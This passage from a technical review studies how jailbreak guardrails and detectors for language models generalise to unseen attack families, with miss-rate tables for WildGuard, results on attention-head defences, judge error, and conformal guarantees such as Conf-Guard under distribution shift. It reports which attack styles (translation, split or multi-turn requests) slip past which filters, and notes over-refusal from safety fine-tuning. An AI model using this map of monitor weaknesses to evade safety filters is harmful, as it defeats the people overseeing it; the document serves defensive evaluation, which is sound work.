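| Jailbreaks collected online | 3.3% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| GCG | 2% | 14% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| TAP | 6% | 9% | 3% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 50% | 13% | 8% |
| Requests in Bengali | 79.7% | 14.9% | 4.4% |
| ActorAttack | 75.7% | 64.8% | 15% |
| X-Teaming | 98% | 71% | 96% |

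A developer who tested WildGuard on only the first five attacks would have found an average miss rate of under 3%, but the average on the other four is 76%. The developer would also have picked the wrong guardrail for those four, since WildGuard does at least as well as GradientCuff on each of the first five attacks but worse on each of the last four.

Results for the two groups may differ because of how the attacks present the request. In the first five attacks, the whole request usually arrives in one English message, surrounded by other text or reworded. DrAttack breaks the request up, the Bengali prompts translate it, and ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread it over a conversation. Whether the attacker reacts to the guardrail explains less, because TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming all react to it, yet WildGuard stopped nearly all of the TAP and LLM-Fuzzer attacks.

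The last column is more stable because the model itself refuses many of the prompts that WildGuard misses. Of the four attacks that often got past WildGuard, three produced harmful output at most 15% of the time. The fourth, X-Teaming, which was also the exception without a guardrail, produced it 96% of the time.

### When protection does carry over

Some defences work against attacks that their developers left out of training. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. Its defence adjusts the strength of a fifth of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text, without changing the model's weights. It learns these adjustments from only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. When the harmful prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak, five models rejected an average of 96.44% of test prompts across nine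 attack types. The average was 96.58% when the training prompts came from three attack types.

Adding known jailbreaks to the training set made almost no difference, as one would expect if the defence had learned to respond to harmful requests in general. The defence trained on plain requests cut the share of the same test prompts that got through from about 29% in the undefended models to under 4%. Models with this defence still answered 98.5% of ordinary harmless requests, but they refused 10.3% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a goal in football.

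The average makes the test look broader than it was. One of the nine attacks is just plain harmful requests, the same kind as the training data. Six others are similar to one another, since they all search for strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the request. Only PAIR and a set of human-written jailbreaks reword the request or put it in a new setting. After training on plain requests alone, the models rejected about 94% of the prompts from each of these two. That is still a strong result for PAIR, since the undefended models rejected only 49% of its prompts. The rejection rate for PAIR fell to about 82% when it could revise its prompts against the defended model.

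Even with good protection, the failure rate on one attack family isn't a safe estimate for another. On DeepSeek-7B, the defence trained on plain requests rejected all 235 plain harmful requests, so the zero-failure bound would put its failure rate at no more than about 1.3%. But 36 of 235 PAIR prompts succeeded, or 15.3%. Although the defence helped greatly against PAIR, a developer relying on the plain-request result would have underestimated PAIR's success rate by a factor of at least twelve.

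Obidov and colleagues also tried ordinary safety fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. After training on 15 harmful examples from three attack types and 15 harmless ones, the models rejected 96.1% of attacks, including types not in the training data. But they answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests, down from 99%, and a model that refuses nearly everything will appear to resist new attacks. The largest model, Gemma-3-27B, rejected 99% of attacks while answering 96.4% of harmless requests, but with 120 training examples instead of 30, it answered only 70% of harmless requests. Developers use far more data, so the experiment gives little idea of how well their safety training protects against new attack families.

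In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a detector for models that read images as well as text, without using any jailbreak examples. They trained classifiers on plain harmful and harmless inputs to score how unsafe an input looks at each layer of the model. A second network learned the usual pattern of these scores for harmless inputs, and the detector flags inputs that depart from it. Its average AUROC over six attacks was between 0.97 and 0.98 on each of three models.

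Older detectors varied far more in the same test. On LLaVA, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.990 for one attack and 0.035 for another, so harmless inputs outscored the second attack's inputs more than 96% of the time. The new detector's lowest AUROC on any model was 0.88. It ranks attacks above harmless inputs more consistently across attacks, but Liang and colleagues compare the detectors by AUROC, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks. MTK missed almost all SAA prompts on Llama-3 despite an AUROC of 0.918. The detection rate for each attack at a low false-positive rate would show whether the new detector avoids this problem.

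*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector, AdvGuard, on three of four families of attacks that try to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions, then tested it on the fourth. It repeated the test with each family held out in turn. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and flagged no harmless prompts. All four families have the same goal, which probably gives a detector something constant to recognise, whereas jailbreaks can ask for anything from malware to weapons instructions. The harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the false-positive rate could be higher on real traffic.

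### How new was the new family?

These results partly fit a pattern in which protection carries over best when the new attack does not change what the defence recognises. AttentionSwitch did well on token-search attacks, which leave the original request readable, and somewhat less well on attacks that reword it. WildGuard did badly when the request was split into pieces, written in Bengali or spread over several messages.

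The names and descriptions of attacks are a poor guide to whether a particular defence will catch them at similar rates. SAA and nanoGCG both add optimised suffixes, but on Llama-3 MTK caught 0.2% of one and 95.2% of the other. Rates can also vary within a single method. Tehabsim and colleagues tested three versions of a persuasion attack called PAP that differ only in which language model wrote the prompts. On Llama-2, MTK caught 73.7% of the prompts written by GPT-3.5, 68.2% of those by GPT-4 and 24.3% of those by Llama-2. Each group contains only 19 to 44 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the Llama-2 prompts and the other two groups is large. A developer who had tested only the GPT-4 version might have expected MTK to work about as well against all of PAP.

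The design of the defence matters too. ASGuard, another defence that adjusts attention heads, used the same 30 training examples as the version of AttentionSwitch trained on three attack types. Obidov and colleagues tested both on the same prompts. AttentionSwitch raised the average rejection rate from 71% to 96.6%, while ASGuard raised it only to 79.5%. The distance between training and test attacks was the same for both defences, so it can't explain the difference.

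This makes it hard to use past successes to predict the next one. A developer would need to find a measure of distance that suits the defence and show, on several held-out families, that larger distances go with higher failure rates. Neither Tehabsim and colleagues nor Obidov and colleagues tested such a measure. Without one, a high average over held-out families is evidence about attacks resembling those families, and the lowest result among them shows how badly the defence can do on one new family.

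### When the judge errs more on some attacks

Attack success rates also depend on a judge, and some apparent differences between families may come from its mistakes. Let p be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share t of the successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, the measured rate is

measured ASR = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Two families with the same p can get different measured rates if t or f differs between them.

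*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The second set contains 330 answers to eight attacks, with outright refusals removed, and people labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of these answers, and JailbreakBench's judge agreed on 85.5%. The published scores for JailbreakBench's judge imply that it counted 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. It therefore caught about 75% of the real successes (t) and wrongly counted about 12% of the other answers as successes (f).

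The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate (ASR). In *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced this set of answers, the HarmBench method had a precision of 52.7%, so only about half of the successes it counted were real. Its other scores imply that it counted 112 successes where people found 73, an ASR of 34% instead of 22%.

Errors like these can make attack families appear to differ when they don't. Suppose two attacks each truly succeed 10% of the time, and the judge misses a quarter of the successes, as in JailbreakBench. When the first attack fails, the model refuses outright, and the judge always recognises the refusal, so the measured ASR is 7.5%. When the second fails, the model gives a vague or useless answer, and the judge counts 12% of these answers as harmful, which is also JailbreakBench's rate. The second attack's measured ASR is therefore about 18%, and a developer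 would see it as more than twice as dangerous as the first.

Angell, Brinkmann and He ran into this problem in their experiments, where weaker judges often counted answers as jailbreaks merely because the model had not refused. Mu's results don't show how large the effect is for each attack family, because Mu gives error rates only for each set of answers as a whole. The two sets share only one attack, PAIR, and only one of them includes refusals.

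Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence in a guardrail test where WildGuard checked the model's answers instead of the prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answers were harmful. Three of the attacks use fixed prompts, so their results with and without WildGuard are comparable. Without WildGuard, GPT-4o counted about 78 harmful answers to the jailbreaks collected online, and WildGuard let about 20 through (26%). It let through about 89 of 136 for ActorAttack (65%) and about 11 of 14 for the Bengali requests (79%). GPT-4o also makes mistakes, and the Bengali count is very small, but the two models' judgments differed much more often on some attacks than on others.

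WildGuard flagged about 58 of the 78 harmful answers to the jailbreaks collected online and about 47 of the 136 harmful answers to ActorAttack. If WildGuard had been the judge, the measured success rate would have been about a quarter lower for the online jailbreaks and about two-thirds lower for ActorAttack, ignoring any answers that only WildGuard flagged.

Human checks can reveal such errors if they cover each attack family. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that HarmBench had marked as harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Obidov and colleagues had a person check 180 answers to harmful prompts, and the automated judge agreed with 96.1% of the person's verdicts. Their judge had the simpler task of deciding whether the model had withheld help, and they do not report agreement separately for each attack.

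The same doubt applies to Kirch and colleagues' results, because their probes learned to predict labels produced by HarmBench. If HarmBench made different mistakes on the missing attack, a probe could correctly predict the model's behaviour and still score badly. Kirch and colleagues compared HarmBench with a second judge, and the two ranked combinations of attack and model similarly, with a correlation of 0.82. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain all of the drop in accuracy, but measuring its share would require hand-labelled answers from each missing attack.

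## Conformal guarantees when attack strategies are unseen

A developer who cannot predict how a detector will perform on new attacks might want a guarantee instead. Conformal prediction provides one for any detector and any distribution of attacks, as long as the calibration and future attacks are exchangeable. A new attack strategy breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Setting a threshold by rank

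The most common version is split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) credits to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It splits the data into two separate parts, one to train the detector and the other, called the calibration set, to set its threshold.

Suppose the detector gives every input a score, and a higher score means that the input looks more harmless. The developer then takes three steps:

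1. Score n known attacks that played no part in training the detector.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the miss rate the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Flag every future input that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration attacks and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is the 95th lowest score, so four of the attacks score above it.

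Adding a new attack's score to the 99 calibration scores gives 100 scores. If the 100 attacks are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The detector catches the attack whenever the new score is among the lowest 95, which happens with probability 95/100. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up, and ties can only raise it.

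This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works even for a useless detector. A detector that scores inputs at random will still catch 95% of attacks, but its threshold will be so high that it also flags about 95% of harmless inputs. With fewer than 19 calibration attacks, k is larger than n, and the developer can guarantee 95% only by flagging everything.

The guarantee also applies only to the kind of input in the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on harmless prompts, so the guarantee does not cover the detection of attacks.

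### What the 95% averages over

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer draws only one and keeps the threshold it gives. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that if the attacks are independent and the scores have no ties, the resulting detection rate follows a Beta distribution. For 99 attacks and α = 0.05, this is Beta(95, 5). Its mean is 95%, but about 44% of calibration sets lead to a lower rate, and about 2.5% lead to a rate below 90%. A larger calibration set narrows the spread.

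Attacks that share a template can lower the average detection rate as well as widen its spread. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, work out the extreme case where calibration scores come in clusters of identical values. If the 99 attacks came from 11 templates, with nine identically scored attacks per template, they would provide only as much information as 11 independent attacks. For an attack from a new template, the average detection rate would be 91.7% instead of 95%, and about one in twelve calibration sets would give a rate below 80%.

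Like Davidov and colleagues' bounds, the guarantee is an average over attacks, so it can hide poor coverage of one attack family. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports this kind of imbalance in medical screening models with a coverage target of 90%. The models met the target overall, but coverage was about 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and only 82% for people aged 60 and over, who had the highest risk of disease. A jailbreak detector could similarly catch 99% of role-play attacks but only 82% of translated ones.

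The usual fix is to calibrate each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. In the screening study, this brought every group to 90% coverage, but the system then referred 71.2% of cases in the oldest group to a clinician, up from 58.6%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) warns that the results become unstable when some groups have few calibration examples.

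For jailbreaks, a 95% target would require at least 19 calibration attacks from every family. The family of an incoming prompt is also unknown, so the developer would have to apply the strictest family's threshold to every prompt and accept more false alarms. Separate calibration covers only the families on the developer's list, because a new family has no calibration attacks of its own.

### Counting some misses as worse than others

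So far every missed attack has counted the same, but helping someone build a weapon is worse than writing an insult. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from a miss rate to an average loss. The developer assigns each miss a loss between 0 and 1, then picks the lowest threshold at which the losses on the calibration attacks total at most α(n + 1) − 1. The expected loss on a new attack is then at most α, provided the new attack is exchangeable with the calibration attacks.

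With 99 attacks and α = 0.05, the losses can total at most 4. That allows four misses with a loss of 1, or forty with a loss of 0.1. If every miss has a loss of 1, the rule gives the same threshold as before.

The conformal guarantee holds only if making the detector stricter never increases the loss on any attack. *Conformal Risk Control* gives an example where this condition fails and the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. A loss that counts missed attacks meets the condition, because a stricter threshold catches every attack that a looser one catches.

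### Stopping a conversation before the attack succeeds

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies these ideas to attacks that unfold over several turns. Each time the model drafts an answer, Conf-Guard scores the conversation so far, and a low score again means a jailbreak looks likely. If the score is at or below the threshold, Conf-Guard withholds the draft and ends the conversation.

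The calibration set contains only malicious conversations, each with a label marking the first harmful answer. Conf-Guard stops a conversation in time if the score falls to the threshold no later than that answer. The developer therefore takes each conversation's lowest score up to that point, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold to the one in position ⌈(n + 1)γ⌉, where n is the number of conversations and γ is the share of attacks to block. With 416 conversations and γ = 0.95, the threshold is the 397th lowest score, and 19 of the calibration attacks would still succeed.

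By the rank argument, if a new attack is exchangeable with the calibration conversations, Conf-Guard stops it in time with probability at least γ, so the attack success rate is at most 1 − γ. An attack that never gets a harmful answer from the model counts as blocked, so the bound applies to the model and the detector together. A developer who replaces the model therefore needs new calibration conversations.

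To test the bound, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash attack Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 attack GPT-5, using 13 known strategies and ten topics. They also used attack prompts written by human testers. For each of these three sources, they ran the target model once normally and once with instructions that made it unusually compliant, which gave six datasets.

Conf-Guard took its scores from existing classifiers, six when it could read the model's answers and seven when it saw only the prompts. In the prompts-only setting, the bound applies to malicious prompts that receive an answer. Zhang and colleagues tested 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier and found no violations, apart from small dips that chance can explain.

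In these tests the calibration and test conversations came from the same dataset, which is the case the theorem covers. The result confirms that the method works as designed, but it is not evidence about new attacks. The bound also depends on who decides what counts as harmful, and in these datasets the target model labelled its own answers. Three people checked a tenth of the jailbreak conversations from the compliant models and agreed with the automatic labels 95.5% of the time.

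The theorem places no limit on how many harmless conversations Conf-Guard ends by mistake. Adding a measure of how much the latest turn differs from ordinary harmless ones reduced these mistakes, but meeting a strict target can still require ending many harmless conversations. With the compliant models and a threshold that ended 5% of harmless conversations, the version of Conf-Guard that had done best on separate data let through 3.4% of the attacks on GPT-5, 12.5% of those on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 47.2% of the human-written attacks. When it ended 15% of harmless conversations, 19.1% of the human-written attacks still succeeded, so a developer who wanted to limit them to 5% would have to end even more harmless conversations.

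Zhang and colleagues also report that the guarantee held with as few as 15 calibration conversations. With that many, Conf-Guard can guarantee a target above 15/16, or 93.75%, only by ending every conversation immediately. Small calibration sets also make the result for a single developer less certain. Ramos and colleagues calculate that with 30 independent calibration examples and a 90% target, there is a 15% chance that the true rate is below 85% and a 4% chance that it is below 80%.

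### Attackers from a fixed pool

Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than people often think. It applies to whole conversations, not to the turns within them. In their example, attackers are drawn at random from a finite pool and each is asked to try as hard as possible to jailbreak the model. The conversations are exchangeable even if an attacker changes tactics after every refusal. They suggest that a developer could do this in practice by hiring randomly chosen teams of professional testers.

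The argument is right to cover attacks that adapt within a conversation, since many do and a guarantee that excluded them would be of little use. But it also assumes that the attackers who appear after release come from the pool that supplied the calibration attacks. Choosing test teams at random makes the calibration attacks representative of attacks by such teams, but not of attacks by criminals or by hobbyists who trade jailbreaks online.

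Even if the same people attack before and after release, their methods can change. Suppose the pool has 100 equally active attackers. Conf-Guard stops 96% of the attacks by 99 of them and none by the last, who has found a new method. Overall, it stops 95.04% of attacks, just above a 95% target. If the method then spreads to half the pool, the rate falls to 48%.

Qian and colleagues limit their conformal guarantee to new prompts from a known attack method. Zhang and colleagues list newly developed attack methods among the limitations of Conf-Guard and leave possible remedies, such as weighted conformal prediction, to future work.

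### What happens to the theorem under a new strategy

The rank argument fails because a new kind of attack is no longer equally likely to take any position among the calibration scores. It could land in the top five positions every time. Let q be the threshold and G(q) the share of the new family's attacks that score at or below it. The detection rate for the new family is then simply

coverage on the new family = G(q)

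Ramos and colleagues derive this for any new distribution whose scores are independent of the calibration set. Calibration ensures that q is high enough for the old attacks, but it does not constrain G, because no calibration attack came from the new family.

A small example shows how wide the range of outcomes is. A developer has nine calibration attacks, with scores of 8, 12, 15, 21, 26, 30, 37, 44 and 61, and wants to catch 80% of attacks. The threshold is the score in position ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, which is 44. The next attacks come from a new family whose scores are spread evenly over some range:

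| Range of the new family's scores | Share at or below 44 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 100% |
| 20 to 60 | 60% |
| 40 to 80 | 10% |
| 50 to 90 | 0% |

The developer would have the same nine scores, the same threshold and the same stated guarantee of 80% in all four cases. More calibration attacks from the old families would not show which row applies.

Calibrating each known group separately does not help either. When all groups of patients share a threshold, *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds a group's coverage error by two terms. The first reflects how far the group differs from the pooled calibration data, and the second reflects how far its scores shift between calibration and use. Neither pooled nor separate calibration controls the second term.

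A small shift lowers coverage only a little. In one example, Ramos and colleagues assume that the scores are the sizes of normally distributed errors. If the errors become 10% larger, coverage falls from 90% to about 87%. If the errors double, their formula gives coverage of about 59%.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The bound is informative when the new attacks resemble the old ones. If the new prompts are unlike any in the calibration set, the distance can be close to its maximum of 1, and the bound then allows coverage to fall almost to zero.

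Coverage can collapse when the test data differ from the calibration data. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated language models for computer security on one dataset and tested them on another. For each input, the method gives a set of possible labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. In all 12 tests, the set was empty for at least 96% of inputs. An empty set cannot contain the right label, so coverage was at most 4%.

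The empty sets should have been rare, so their frequency made the failure obvious. A jailbreak filter with a single threshold gives no such sign, because it lets through an attack that scores above the threshold just as it would a harmless prompt.

Rewording prompts can make a safety classifier less accurate, even when the kinds of request stay the same. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to sort prompts into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk, using only plainly worded examples. It classified 78.5% of plain prompts correctly, but only 59.1% of prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard. These figures measure accuracy, not coverage, but a threshold set on the plain prompts would rely on scores from a classifier that is much less accurate on the rewritten ones.

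### Ten strategies for calibration and three for testing

Zhang and colleagues tested Conf-Guard under a shift of this kind. They calibrated it on conversations that used 10 of their 13 strategies, then tested it on the other three (ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door). The test used one of the six datasets, with the compliant version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, and was repeated with each classifier. The bound held in most cases but failed in some, such as when the scores came from LlamaPromptGuard-2, a small classifier that reads only prompts. They conclude that their scores are fairly robust and that exchangeability matters.

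The theorem gives no guarantee once the attack strategies differ. Where the bound still held, the scores for the three new strategies must have happened to fall on the right side of the old threshold often enough. This is useful evidence about these scores, but a different choice of strategies could have given a different result. The experiment tried only one of the 286 ways to leave out three of the 13 strategies.

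The shift was also milder than a newly invented method might cause. The same language model wrote the attacks for all 13 strategies, on the same ten topics and against the same target. All three test strategies work towards the harmful request over several turns, as do some of the ten calibration strategies, such as Chain of Attack. Attack families can differ far more than these do, as WildGuard's miss rates for AutoDAN and X-Teaming showed.

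The failure with LlamaPromptGuard-2 fits one possible explanation for the successes. A new strategy changes the prompts, but the harmful answer it eventually produces may look much like the answers to older attacks, so a detector that reads answers might keep its coverage better than one that reads only prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test this, and one classifier is too little evidence to establish it. A direct test would leave out each strategy in turn and compare the two kinds of detector on the same conversations.

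## Reweighting old attack data to match new attacks

A conformal threshold gives every calibration attack equal weight, including attacks that look nothing like current ones. Weighted conformal prediction, which Zhang and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy for Conf-Guard, gives more weight to the calibration attacks that most resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) and proved that it restores the full guarantee under certain conditions. Those conditions can hold when attackers use known attacks in a new mix, but usually not when they use a new family of attacks.

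### The weighted threshold

The weights come from the density ratio, which measures how much more likely an input x is under the new distribution than under the calibration distribution:

w(x) = (density of x among new attacks) / (density of x among calibration attacks)

Suppose translated attacks used to make up a third of all attacks and now make up two-thirds, with no other change. Each translated attack then has a ratio of 2, and every other attack has a ratio of 0.5.

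As before, a higher score means that an input looks more harmless, and the detector flags everything at or below the threshold. To set the threshold for a new prompt x, the developer takes four steps:

1. Give each of the n calibration attacks its ratio w(Xᵢ), and give the new prompt its ratio w(x).
2. Divide each ratio by the total of all n + 1, so that the weights sum to 1. Calibration attack i gets pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)), and the new prompt gets w(x) divided by the same total.
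3. Place each calibration attack's weight at its score, and place the new prompt's weight at infinity, above every possible score.
4. Add up the weights from the lowest score upwards. The threshold is the score at which the running total first reaches 1 − α.

Placing the new prompt's weight at infinity assumes the worst case, in which the new attack looks more harmless than any known one. Ordinary split conformal prediction makes the same assumption and is the special case where all the weights are equal. Each weight is then 1/(n + 1), and the running total of the weights reaches 1 − α at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

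In the earlier example, nine calibration attacks scored 8, 12, 15, 21, 26, 30, 37, 44 and 61, and a target of 80% gave a threshold of 44. Suppose the attacks scoring 30, 44 and 61 are translated and have a ratio of 2 each, while the other six have 0.5 each, for a total of 9. A new translated prompt adds 2, so the running total, counted from the lowest score up, has to reach 80% of 11, or 8.8. It is 7 after the attack scoring 44 and 9 after the attack scoring 61, so the threshold rises to 61.

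The proof adapts the rank argument. If all n + 1 attacks are exchangeable and we see them without knowing their order, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probabilities are instead proportional to the density ratios, so a translated attack is four times as likely to be the new one as an untranslated one. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the threshold computed from these unequal probabilities still catches a new attack with probability at least 1 − α.

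### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee covers only covariate shift. Assuming covariate shift is safe for a prompt's complete text but not for a summary of it. However, Lin, Li and colleagues say in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2026) that estimating density ratios directly from text is infeasible, so developers have to use a summary such as an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text). A more detailed summary makes the covariate-shift assumption safer but the ratio harder to estimate.

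Using known attack families avoids this problem. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if a shift comes entirely from one simple variable, the ratio for that variable is enough. If the families' shares change but the distribution of prompts within each family stays the same, a prompt's density ratio is its family's new share divided by the family's old share. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates the method with two groups that change in frequency but keep their own score distributions.

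Reweighting also requires that any input that can occur among the new attacks had some chance of occurring among the calibration attacks. If a family had no chance of appearing in the calibration set, its old share is zero and the ratio has no finite value.

Reweighting can require a large calibration set when an attack family was rare in the old data. True density ratios average 1 over the calibration distribution, so the ratios of n calibration attacks add up to roughly n, and a new prompt with ratio w gets about w/(n + w) of the total weight. For a 95% target, the threshold is finite only if that share is at most 5%, which takes about 19w calibration attacks. With w = 1, this is the usual minimum of 19. If a family grows from 0.5% of attacks to 20%, its ratio is 40, and the developer needs about 760 calibration attacks.

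*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that under standard covariate shift, the new distribution also cannot depend on which calibration examples the developer drew. An attacker who probes the finished detector and keeps the prompts that get past its threshold breaks this condition, because the developer set the threshold using the calibration examples.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

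Developers rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They label each old input 0 and each new input 1, and the classifier learns to estimate p̂(x), the probability that x is new. The estimated ratio is the odds:

ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x))

An input gets a weight of 4 if the classifier assigns it an 80% probability of being new, and 0.25 if the probability is 20%. If the two samples differ in size, all the odds are off by the same factor, which cancels when the developer divides by the total weight.

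This works well on simple data. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They aimed for 90% coverage and created a shift by sampling some measurements more often than others. Over 5,000 trials, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted measurements on average. Weighting by the true ratio raised this to 90.8%, and weights estimated with either of two kinds of classifier raised it to 91.0%. One classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of being new, which would have made its weight infinite, so they kept the forest's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

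Jailbreak prompts are much harder to describe than wing sections. The classifier also needs examples of the new attacks, though it doesn't need data on whether they succeeded. Someone has to pick these examples out from the incoming prompts first, because most incoming prompts are harmless, and with a random sample the ratio would give more weight to old attacks that resemble ordinary requests.

Once a developer has confirmed examples of new attacks, reweighting may no longer be necessary. The developer can run the detector on those examples and set a threshold from their scores, and 19 examples are enough for a 95% target. Reweighting helps more when labels are harder to get than prompts. Conf-Guard's calibration, for example, requires someone to mark the first harmful answer in each conversation. A developer with many new attack conversations but no such labels could reweight older, labeled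 conversations to match the new ones.

Estimated weights can also do harm when the attacks have not changed. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* points out that if the old and new data are exchangeable, equal weights guarantee coverage but estimated weights do not.

### When few old attacks resemble the new ones

Giving some calibration attacks more weight than others leaves less information to set the threshold with. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry about as much information:

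effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the wing-section experiment, coverage varied more between trials with weighting than without it. The spread was almost the same as with weighting when Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only as many calibration points as the effective sample size. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also describes how weighting reduces reliability by shrinking the effective sample size.

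Suppose a developer has 200 calibration attacks, of which 190 have a weight of 0.1 and 10 have a weight of 2. The weights sum to 19 + 20 = 39 and their squares to 1.9 + 40 = 41.9, so the effective sample size is 39²/41.9, or about 36. If a new prompt has a weight of 5, the total weight becomes 44 and the prompt accounts for 5/44 of it, or about 11%. The calibration attacks account for the other 89%, so the running total cannot reach 95% at any finite score. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the detector must block the prompt whatever its score.

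The effective sample size doesn't show this problem, since an ordinary calibration set of 36 attacks would easily support a 95% threshold. The problem comes from the new prompt's weight, which the formula for effective sample size leaves out. If that weight were 2, the new prompt's share of the total weight would be 4.9%, just low enough for a finite threshold, which would be the highest score in the calibration set.

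The sum of the weights is more informative. True density ratios for 200 attacks should add up to about 200, but these weights add up to 39. If the developer scaled them correctly, the shortfall suggests that about four-fifths of the new attacks are of kinds that the calibration set barely contains.

Blocking every unfamiliar prompt means blocking harmless ones too, but it is the correct response to missing data if the developer insists on catching 95% of new attacks. It also shows the developer that the old attacks are not enough. Changes that keep the threshold finite can hide this problem.

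### Safety classifiers whose weights collapsed

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested reweighting on four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, and ShieldGemma has 9 billion. In deployment, an alarm for changed traffic would trigger the reweighting, but Leong evaluated the alarm and the reweighting separately.

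The conformal method returned a set of possible labels for each prompt, with the aim that 90% of the sets would contain the correct label. Leong used 300 calibration prompts and 200 test prompts from each of three collections, and estimated the density ratio with logistic regression on embeddings of 768 to 4,096 numbers. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10 to keep them stable.

The table shows coverage without weights and then with them, calculated from the losses and gains that Leong reports.

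| Classifier | Public jailbreaks | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

Only DeBERTa improved substantially, and only on two of the collections. For the other three classifiers, every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1, so relevant calibration prompts counted no more than irrelevant ones. This happened because logistic regression had many numbers per prompt and only a few hundred prompts, which let it separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new.

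The effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, because equal weights always give the maximum. A developer who checked only this figure would have mistaken the failure for a perfect match between old and new prompts.

Some of the small gains that remained came from the formula. Leong fixed the new prompt's weight at 1 instead of using its own ratio. With 300 calibration prompts weighted 0.1 each, the total including the new prompt is 31, and reaching 90% of it takes 279 calibration prompts, or 93% of them. This moved the threshold from about the 90th percentile of the calibration scores to the 93rd, regardless of what the new prompts looked like.

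The original method would have failed more visibly. If the logistic regression was equally confident about the new prompts, each would have had the maximum weight of 10, a quarter of the total. The remaining three quarters would have fallen short of the 90% target, so the threshold would have been infinite and every set would have contained both labels. Leong's fixed weight prevented this, and the code also returned the highest calibration score whenever the running total fell short of the target.

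Shortening the embeddings improved coverage on the public jailbreaks. Leong reduced each embedding to 32 numbers using principal component analysis, which compresses a list of numbers while keeping as much of the variation as possible. Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. ShieldGemma's reached 89.5%, up from 69% without weights and 13 points higher than with the collapsed weights. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 numbers, and Llama Guard's did too at 128. Leong did not measure whether the shorter embeddings restored coverage on paraphrases or suffixes.

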